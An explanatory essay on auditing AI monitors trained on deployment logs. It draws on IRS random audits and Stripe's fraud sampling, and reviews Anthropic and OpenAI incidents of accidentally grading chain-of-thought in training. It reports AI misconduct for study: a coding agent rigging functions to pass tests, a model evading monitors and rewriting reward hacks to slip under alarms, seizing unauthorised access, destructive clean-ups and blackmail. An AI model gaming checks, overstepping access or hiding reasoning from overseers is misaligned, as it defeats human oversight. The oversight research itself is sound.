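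The agency has also changed how it draws the sample. For tax year 2021, AI models helped select all 4,000 returns. Every return had a chance of entering a first group of 1,500, while the IRS picked the other 2,500 because an audit was likely to change the tax owed by a large amount. Officials told GAO that the smaller sample would make the tax-gap estimate less certain. It also includes fewer returns of some kinds. The number claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, fell from more than 2,500 to fewer than 500. The IRS is exploring whether to fill such gaps with operational audits, which would bring back selective labels unless the agency corrects for how it chose those audits.

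Staff cuts have since added to the pressure. The IRS had 27,217 examination and collection employees in fiscal year 2024 and 17,517 in January 2026, according to TIGTA figures reported by Taxgirl (2026). The division for small businesses and the self-employed started no new examinations from March 2025 until the fiscal year ended that September. Its examiners carry out the random audits, but it is unclear whether the pause included those audits.

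The IRS has also delayed the tax-gap update planned for autumn 2025. According to Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts*, the existing projections rely partly on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016. In September 2026, GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) still had no estimate of total tax owed for any year after 2022. Without newer figures, it is hard to tell whether the staff cuts have affected compliance. A developer that stopped reviewing random transcripts would also find it hard to tell whether failures had increased, because its count of flagged failures would look normal.

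### Letting some blocked payments through

Card-fraud systems also lack labels for the payments they block. Stripe, a payments company, scores each payment for fraud and blocks those with high scores. A blocked payment never produces a complaint from the cardholder, so Stripe can't learn whether it was fraudulent. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk about his work at Stripe, Manapat describes a model that performed much worse when the company retrained it after a year of blocking. He attributes most of the decline to blocking's effect on the data, though he accepts that fraudsters also adapt.

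His basic remedy is to let through a random 5% of the payments the system would otherwise block and give each a weight of 20. In his made-up example, the system blocks payments that score above 50. Of a million payments, 900,000 score below that, and 10,000 of them turn out to be fraudulent. The other 100,000 score above it. Stripe lets 5,000 of these through, and 4,000 prove fraudulent, so it estimates that the full 100,000 include 4,000 × 20 = 80,000 frauds. The estimated recall is therefore 80,000 / (80,000 + 10,000), or 89%. Stripe can use the same weights when it retrains the model.

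Manapat then improves on the flat 5% by letting through payments just above the threshold more often than those with very high scores, which are almost certain to be fraud. Stripe learns more about where to set the threshold from the payments close to it. A company can set a monthly budget for the losses it accepts in return for this information.

Stripe learns what happens to the payments it allows but not to those it blocks. In the abstract for another talk of the same title, Manapat warns that a new model will therefore be biased towards the fraud that the old one failed to block. A monitor that reads stored transcripts has the reverse problem. The gap in the deployment log is among the cases the monitor didn't flag, so its successor learns from the failures it caught.

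Sampling a log also does no new harm. Stripe has to let a fraud happen before it can observe the outcome, whereas an unflagged transcript already exists and only needs to be reviewed. The developer can draw the sample months later if it has kept the transcripts. But Stripe eventually hears from a cardholder who knows whether the payment was genuine, while the developer gets only the reviewer's judgement, which may be wrong.

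### How many transcripts to review

If a share *r* of transcripts contains a failure, the chance of finding none in *n* random transcripts is

(1 − *r*)^*n*

For small *r*, the chance of finding no failures falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*r*. A developer therefore needs about 3,000 reviews for a 95% chance of finding at least one failure that occurs once in 1,000 transcripts, and about 300,000 for one that occurs once in 100,000. At five minutes per transcript, 3,000 reviews take 250 hours and 300,000 take 25,000 hours, which is more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. A long coding session would take much more than five minutes to check.

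After 3,000 reviews without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. A log of a million transcripts could still contain nearly 1,000 failures.

Estimating recall takes more reviews than finding one failure. In the worked example, the monitor flags 920 failures and misses 1,080. Reviewing a random 1% of the unflagged transcripts, or about 10,000, should turn up around 11 of the misses, each representing 100. The count will vary by chance, falling between 8 and 14 about 70% of the time. That gives an estimated recall between 40% and 53%, when the true figure is 46%. This is imprecise, but it would be enough to show that a developer who assumed 90% recall was badly wrong.

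### Sampling some scores more than others

A developer can find more failures with the same effort by sampling more heavily where the monitor was less certain. Suppose 100,000 unflagged transcripts have scores between 0.1 and 0.8 and contain 800 of the missed failures. The other 900,000 score below 0.1 and contain 280. The developer reviews 1,000 transcripts from the middle band (1%) and 90 from the low band (0.01%). Each failure found in the middle band then counts as 100 failures, and each one found in the low band counts as 10,000.

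This gives the right total, 1,080, on average. Reviewers should find about eight failures in the middle band, which count as 800, and an average of 0.028 in the low band, which count as 280. But about 97% of the time, they find no failures in the low band and the estimate is around 800, so the developer may think that the low band has none. In most of the remaining cases, they find one there, and the estimate jumps to around 10,800.

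If *F* is the number of failures in a band and *p* the share of the band that the developer reviews, the variance of the estimate is approximately

*F*₁/*p*₁ + *F*₂/*p*₂

The middle band contributes 800 / 0.01 = 80,000, and the low band contributes 280 / 0.0001 = 2,800,000. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the 90 transcripts in the low band. The table compares other ways to divide the same 1,090 reviews.

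| Design | Reviews in middle band | Reviews in low band | Failures found, on average | Standard deviation of the estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.01% | 1,000 | 90 | 8.0 | about 1,700 |
| Same share of both bands | 109 | 981 | 1.2 | about 1,000 |
| Smallest possible variance | 393 | 697 | 3.4 | about 750 |

The first design is best for collecting training examples but worst for estimating the total. The last design is a compromise, but the developer can't calculate it without knowing where the failures are. The developer could reasonably set a minimum audit rate for the low band, as Henderson and colleagues do for their bins. The minimum is especially important for shared misses, which may score close to zero because the monitor detects nothing wrong with them.

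Large weights are also risky in training. Stripe's weight of 20 is modest, but a low-band transcript with a weight of 10,000 would count as much as 10,000 ordinary ones. If the reviewer mislabelled it, the error could dominate the monitor's next training run. The developer could cap the weights for training and keep the full weights for estimating recall.

### Reviewers miss things too

Random sampling corrects for which transcripts get a review, but it can't correct the review itself. If the monitor grades the audit sample, it will give each unflagged transcript the same low score as before and find nothing new. Another model built from the same base may do little better. When a reviewer recognises a share *q* of the failures, the chance of finding none becomes

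(1 − *qr*)^*n*

A reviewer who notices half of the rigged functions needs to read twice as many transcripts to have the same chance of finding one, and will still underestimate the total by half. If the reviewer notices none of them (*q* = 0), no sample is large enough to find one.

The IRS estimates that even trained examiners who check a return almost line by line miss nearly half of what individuals underreport. Its random audits implied that this underreporting left $145 billion a year in tax unpaid for 2014 to 2016, and the agency raised that figure to $278 billion to allow for what the examiners had missed.

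The IRS calculates the adjustment for missed income by comparing examiners. If some consistently find more unreported income than others on similar returns, the IRS assumes that the others missed some, and estimates what the best examiner would have found on every return. GAO reports that this comparison generally requires at least 15 returns with the same kind of income per examiner, so a smaller random sample also makes missed income harder to estimate.

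The method can't correct for evasion that every examiner overlooks, and IRS officials don't know whether its overall figure is too high or too low. In a pilot, they had two groups of examiners independently look for possible problems in returns with incomes above $30 million. Specialists in wealthy taxpayers generally identified different issues from the examiners who normally do the random audits. GAO notes that if the regular examiners generally miss the issues the specialists found, the adjustment would miss them too.

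This supports using reviewers who work in different ways. For the coding agent, one reviewer could read the transcript while another runs the finished code on inputs the tests didn't include. Running the code would expose a rigged function even if the agent's closing message was convincing. An AI reviewer from another company might also help, though Kim and colleagues found that even models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer.

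The developer should assign transcripts to reviewers at random. If reviewers choose their own cases, one may find more failures because they picked harder sessions. Even with random assignment, comparing reviewers requires large samples when failures are rare. If two reviewers each get 10,000 transcripts and one finds ten failures while the other finds four, chance alone could easily produce that difference.

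Giving both reviewers the same transcripts is more informative, because when only one of them finds a failure, we know the other missed it. The IRS told GAO that it can't test its adjustment this way, since it can't audit the same taxpayer twice. A developer doesn't have this limit and could have two reviewers check a random part of the sample, with neither seeing the other's verdict.

Reviewers can also raise false alarms. If 10,000 transcripts contain ten failures and a reviewer wrongly marks 1% of the harmless ones as failures, the roughly 100 false alarms will make the estimated failure rate about 11 times too high. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent failure before the developer counts it or trains on it. This takes little work because there are only about 110 of them.

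Privacy rules may also keep some transcripts out of the sample, such as the Enterprise chats that OpenAI excluded from its replays, and weighting can't make up for their absence. If business customers run most of the long coding sessions, the sample could miss much of the traffic in which rigged functions occur.

GAO's *Tax Administration* (2003) reports that the IRS closed some cases in its first NRP round without contacting the taxpayer or after only a limited audit, which made the random checks less intrusive. A developer could similarly have an AI reviewer read the sample first and send only doubtful transcripts to a person. People would then read fewer private conversations, but they would still have to read a small random share of the transcripts the AI reviewer cleared, to look for failures it missed.

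### What to do with a miss once somebody finds it

Each miss in an audit sample is useful for training and testing the monitor, but it can't fully serve both purposes. If the developer trains the monitor on a rigged function and the monitor then flags it, the monitor may have learned to recognise the trick, or it may have memorised only that transcript.

Splitting the finds between training and testing helps only a little when there are so few. With ten rigged functions, the developer could train the new monitor on five and test it on the other five. Even if the monitor caught all five in the test, its true recall on rigged functions could be as low as 55%, since a monitor with that recall would catch all five about 5% of the time (0.55^5).

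It may be better to keep most of the cases the audits find for testing, and use them as a guide for producing training data. The developer could write new transcripts that use the same trick, or search the log for similar code and have reviewers check the results. In Karne's experiments, training data written to cover a known blind spot greatly improved a classifier's recall, which supports this approach. The test cases should come from different projects than the training examples, so that the monitor can't pass by recognising near-copies.

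The IRS can use the same random audits to train its scoring model and estimate the tax gap, since a later year's returns provide a new sample. A developer can also draw a new audit sample each round. But fine-tuning the policy on the misses should make them rarer, so the next test will require reviewing more transcripts. If rigged functions fall from 1 in 1,000 transcripts to 1 in 5,000, reviewers need 15,000 transcripts instead of 3,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

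## Anthropic's training-data errors: holdouts and records of use

A *holdout* is data or a detector that a developer keeps out of all training so that it can serve as a test, and the test works only if the holdout stays out. Anthropic tried to treat its models' chain of thought similarly, by not rewarding or penalising what a model writes while it reasons. But it mistakenly rewarded or penalised that reasoning while training several models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, has criticised the company for letting this happen more than once.

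Suppose the coding agent writes in its reasoning that it will return the expected answers instead of repairing the function, and then does so. A monitor that reads the reasoning can easily catch this. But if the training reward also depends on the reasoning, the agent can score better either by repairing the function or by rigging it without writing about it. If it does the latter, the function is still broken, and the reasoning no longer shows that the agent rigged it.

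These errors happened during reinforcement learning, not fine-tuning on a deployment log. They matter for the shared-log loop because they show how a developer can spoil a holdout without noticing.

### Three incidents

Anthropic disclosed the largest error in April 2026, in its risk update for Claude Mythos Preview. In about 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes (attempts at a training task), the code that computed the reward had access to the model's chain of thought. Sometimes this code included a preference model, an AI that scores replies. The error affected three kinds of task: operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the partly redacted public version of the update, the passage on the error does not explain how Anthropic found or fixed it.

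Redwood lists two other incidents. A separate technical error exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training, when Redwood thinks each sample may have more influence. Redwood argues that this smaller error should have led Anthropic to change its process so that the same thing couldn't happen again. The Claude Opus 4 incident seems to have happened because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid training on the reasoning.

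It also thinks the larger error would have been easy to catch, because somebody who knew what to look for would probably have seen it by reading 100 random inputs to the reward code. If 8% of inputs contain reasoning, the chance that 100 random ones contain none is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The smaller error would have been much harder to find this way. At a rate of 0.01%, 100 inputs would include an example only about 1% of the time, and a 95% chance of seeing one would require reading about 30,000.

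Redwood's other check is automatic. The developer takes a stored episode, changes only the reasoning and reruns the reward code. If the reward changes by more than its usual random variation, the reward depends on the reasoning. Redwood guesses that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 would have taken a few hours of work, and that a process to catch most such errors before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks. It acknowledges that it is speculating about what happened inside Anthropic.

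### How much the errors mattered

Anthropic doesn't know how much the larger error changed Mythos Preview. It considers it plausible that the error affected the model's ability to keep secrets or to reason without writing its reasoning down. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of transcripts with long chains of thought, compared with about 0% for earlier models. The error may have contributed, but Opus 4.6 was trained with the same error and did not show this ability, which is weak evidence that something else was also involved.

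Anthropic still has moderate confidence that its monitoring will work in most situations, partly because it claims only that a model can't do long, step-by-step thinking about something its written reasoning never mentions. It expects models to leave unflattering facts out of that reasoning.

Redwood takes a fairly similar view of the immediate harm, saying the main result so far is somewhat less reason to trust the reasoning of models that aren't very dangerous anyway. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Claude models write down much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models do, but he doesn't think the accidents are the main cause. He suspects that Claude sometimes reasons in its ordinary output, which training does score, and that the resulting habits spread to the chain of thought.

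Anthropic also mentions this route and an older one. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

People disagree more sharply over what the errors imply about Anthropic's processes. Redwood argues that similar mistakes could be fatal with more capable models, because a developer would rely on safety tests that training had already distorted.

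In the same post, Redwood praised OpenAI for apparently keeping this pressure off its models' reasoning. It later emerged that OpenAI had made a similar mistake. According to Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI built a system to detect training on the chain of thought and scanned past runs with it. OpenAI found that AI graders had seen the reasoning of some recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, during part of their training.

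OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably small. Graders that saw the reasoning agreed with graders that didn't about as often as two graders that didn't see it agreed with each other when given slightly different prompts. Redwood considers 80% of its initial worry answered. But the comparison is too coarse to rule out that seeing the reasoning changed 1% of scores. If 1.5% of episodes were affected, 1% of those would be 0.015% of the training. In a run of ten trillion tokens (the small units of text that a model processes), which is the review's guess, that would be 1.5 billion tokens.

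OpenAI's experiments suggest that this much pressure doesn't noticeably change the properties of reasoning that OpenAI measured. Redwood finds this convincing for those properties, but other properties might change more easily. Redwood estimates a chance of about 3% that the training taught these models to stop mentioning power-seeking goals or other worrying things.

Redwood's earlier praise was reasonable given the public evidence, and OpenAI found the error only because it searched its own training runs. A holdout can be trusted only as far as records show that nobody trained on it.

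### A record for each transcript

Accidental use is an even greater risk in a shared-log loop, because the same store of transcripts supplies two kinds of training and probably some of the tests. A *provenance record* shows where a transcript and its label came from and which training runs have used them. It needs at least five fields, filled in here for an invented transcript in which the coding agent repairs a function properly:

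| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Policy 1 |
| Monitor version | Monitor 1, score 0.04 |
| Reason for selection | Detector D rated it a good example |
| Who or what labelled it | Detector D, as clean; no human review |
| Training runs that used it | Fine-tuning of policy 2 |

Suppose the developer now wants to test policy 3 with detector D, a second monitor that the team believes it has never trained against. No training run for policy 3 used D. To check whether D's output has shaped policy 3 in some other way, the developer traces the records backwards:

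1. List the transcripts used to train policy 3. Some came from policy 2.
2. List the transcripts used to train policy 2. The one in the table is among them.
3. Look for D in the fields for selection and labelling. It appears in both.

The answer is therefore yes, because D chose examples for policy 2 and policy 3 learned from policy 2. Policy 3 may have inherited habits that D tends to approve. If D chose 400 of policy 2's 20,000 examples, the developer might decide that the influence is too small to matter, but it needs the count to judge that. A record covering only policy 3's own training would have omitted this influence, and D would have looked like a test that had played no part in shaping policy 3.

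Anthropic describes a similar path in Mythos Preview's fine-tuning, where it used filters that could read the chain of thought to select some of the data from earlier models' transcripts. It lists this, along with the 8% error, as an exception to its rule against training on monitors with that access.

The five fields would not have revealed the 8% error, because the reward code received the wrong input. For reinforcement learning, the record should also include the exact input to each grader. The training software should write these entries automatically, since a person filling in a form would have recorded the plan, which was to keep the reasoning out of the graders' input.

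Reconstructing such facts afterwards is unreliable. Anthropic looked for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests by scanning about 141,000 transcripts from runs that it believed could have had internet access. An AI agent had searched for those runs and missed a set that also had access. Anthropic came across that set, which contained a fourth incident, in August 2026 while gathering transcripts for METR. A log of each run's actual network connections would have made the missing set easy to find, but a field recording only intended access might not have revealed it.

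### Holding out transcripts, labels or detectors

A developer can hold out transcripts, labels or a whole detector, and each protects a different test. Holding out transcripts prevents a model from passing because it has memorised the test cases, but it doesn't address failures that the monitor can't recognise.

In the worked example, a random tenth of the first log, or 100,000 transcripts, contains about 100 deleted tests and 100 rigged functions. If the developer holds out these transcripts but labels them with the same monitor, the labels will include only 92 failures, 90 deleted tests and two rigged functions. The monitor's measured recall will then be 100%, as it always is against its own labels, instead of its true 46%, even though the transcripts were sampled at random and never used for training.

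The labels must therefore come from elsewhere, such as reviewers who read a random sample or users who report a failure. Those labels are held out if neither the monitor nor the policy trains on them. The developer should usually hold out the transcript as well. If a monitor has already trained on a rigged function marked as clean, testing it on the same function with the correct label partly measures how well it memorised the wrong label.

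Holding out a detector means never using its output to choose, filter, label or reward training examples. Developers can then use the detector to test whether the policy has improved or has only learned to satisfy the monitor used in training.

One of Anthropic's experiments suggests why this matters. The company tested its training monitor on realistic reward hacks, and it caught about 90% of them often enough that it would have raised a severe alarm. Anthropic then asked Mythos Preview to rewrite transcripts of reliably caught hacks to make them harder to detect. After one attempt, all of them remained above the alarm threshold. When Mythos Preview could see the monitor's reasoning and make up to 50 attempts, it pushed about 40% of them below the threshold.

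Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train its models against this monitor. That argument is fair as long as the monitor's verdicts stay out of the reward. If they leaked in, training could supply the repeated feedback, though having a model rewrite transcripts on request only roughly approximates training.

A detector can also miss a failure even if it was kept out of training. Some of the hacks that Anthropic's monitor did not reliably catch completed only the part of the task that would be graded, which is close to what a rigged function does. A held-out detector, like any second monitor, is therefore most useful if it works differently from the first.

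### Indirect use

Anthropic keeps its audits and its monitoring of training and deployment as a test set. When one of these reveals a problem, the team writes a simple, fixed evaluation that reproduces it and uses that evaluation to compare possible fixes. The training data for the fix comes from a source separate from both the test set and the evaluation.

The test set still has some influence, because Anthropic acts on what it finds there. The company acknowledges that repeated tuning against an evaluation can distort it even if no model trains on it directly. Suppose a team tries 20 useless fixes, each with an independent 5% chance of looking effective through luck. The chance that at least one looks effective is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If the team uses the held-out monitor's results to decide which fix to keep, those results influence the policy even though the monitor wasn't part of any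 training run. A complete record would therefore also note which decisions relied on the monitor.

Filters can also miss data made from held-out transcripts. Anthropic excludes public test sets from training with *canary strings*, unique pieces of text that mark a document as test material so that software can filter it out. A paraphrase of the document won't contain the string. Digital fingerprints of files also miss paraphrases, because changing a single character changes the fingerprint.

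Suppose the developer holds out a transcript of a rigged function and asks an AI model to write 50 variations on it for training. An exact-match search will find no copy of the original in the training data, but the next monitor will have trained on 50 versions of its trick. The developer needs to record which transcript each synthetic one came from and apply the original's restrictions to everything derived from it. Comparing transcripts by meaning can catch some unrecorded variations, though it will also flag unrelated sessions where an agent did similar work.

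This limits a developer's use of failures found in random audits as templates for new training data. It is safer to choose a few as seeds before writing any variations and keep the rest out of training data. Similarly, Anthropic states that it built no internal clones or near-clones of its alignment evaluations for training.

### The price of a clean test

If a developer withholds a known failure from training, users keep encountering it. In the worked example, the two logs after the first contain 984 and 968 rigged functions if nothing trains the policy against them. If the developer trained on the ones it had found, and this worked as well as it did for deleted tests, those logs would contain 280 and 78. Keeping all the examples for testing would lead to about 1,600 more rigged functions. This is probably an overestimate, because training on a handful of examples is unlikely to work that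 well.

Anthropic accepts delays of this kind for its subtler problems. Its fix for agentic blackmail, in which a model threatens people to get its way, took several months and used data very different from the test that revealed the problem. The company has deliberately left some behaviours alone, including whistleblowing by its models, because it hasn't done the analysis it would want before training against them. It considers it reasonable to fix simple faults, such as refusing the wrong requests, by adding examples of the correct behaviour directly to the training data.

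Training on all the available data fixes known failures sooner but may leave no good way to tell whether the fix worked. OpenAI ran this risk when it used the same failures of its long-running model for evaluations, training and a new monitor. That was a sensible response to an urgent problem, but if the evaluations closely resemble the training examples, a good score is weak evidence that the fix works beyond those examples.

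Anthropic tried to avoid this choice with Mythos Preview. Early internal users had seen the model do things such as take access it hadn't been given and carry out destructive clean-ups. The company built training tasks that provoked and penalised these kinds of behaviour, but didn't copy the settings where they had happened. It reasons that any later improvement in those settings must come from generalisation. The tasks also gave no reward for finishing the job, so the model had nothing to gain in them by hiding the behaviour better.

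A developer that trains its monitor and model on the same logs could do much the same by withholding particular transcripts while still training against the kind of failure they show. It could also release old holdouts for training as new ones replace them. This works well for failures common enough to appear again in the next random sample. If a failure has been found only once, the developer has to choose between training on the transcript and holding it out. If the failure could cause serious harm, fixing it should probably come first.

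### Current practice

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document a frontier model's safety before continuing any reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI aspires to make these documents safety cases, the structured arguments about risk used in industries such as aviation. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines include keeping automated graders from seeing a model's chain of thought. This recommendation doesn't by itself show that every past or present run has complied.

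The guidelines also recommend write-once storage for agents' transcripts, so that nobody can alter them later. This would protect the transcripts in a provenance record, but a developer would still have to log which training runs used each transcript. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment, which produces the logs that the monitor and the model both learn from.

OpenAI's newer monitoring system gets some labels from a second source. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the first screen checks a model's activations for warning signs, and OpenAI sends a random 5% of what passes to an AI reviewer. This reviewer reads the conversation, the reasoning and the tool use, so it may notice things that the first screen can't. The 5% sample doesn't test the AI reviewer, however. OpenAI's frontier reinforcement-learning runs and internal coding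 traffic go straight to the AI reviewer.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company had introduced safety cases by November. OpenAI also measures how reliably monitors can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, both during training and before deployment. A fall in that measure could indicate that a model's reasoning had become less informative. To find out whether a grader had caused the fall, OpenAI would still need to know which graders saw the reasoning, and in which runs.
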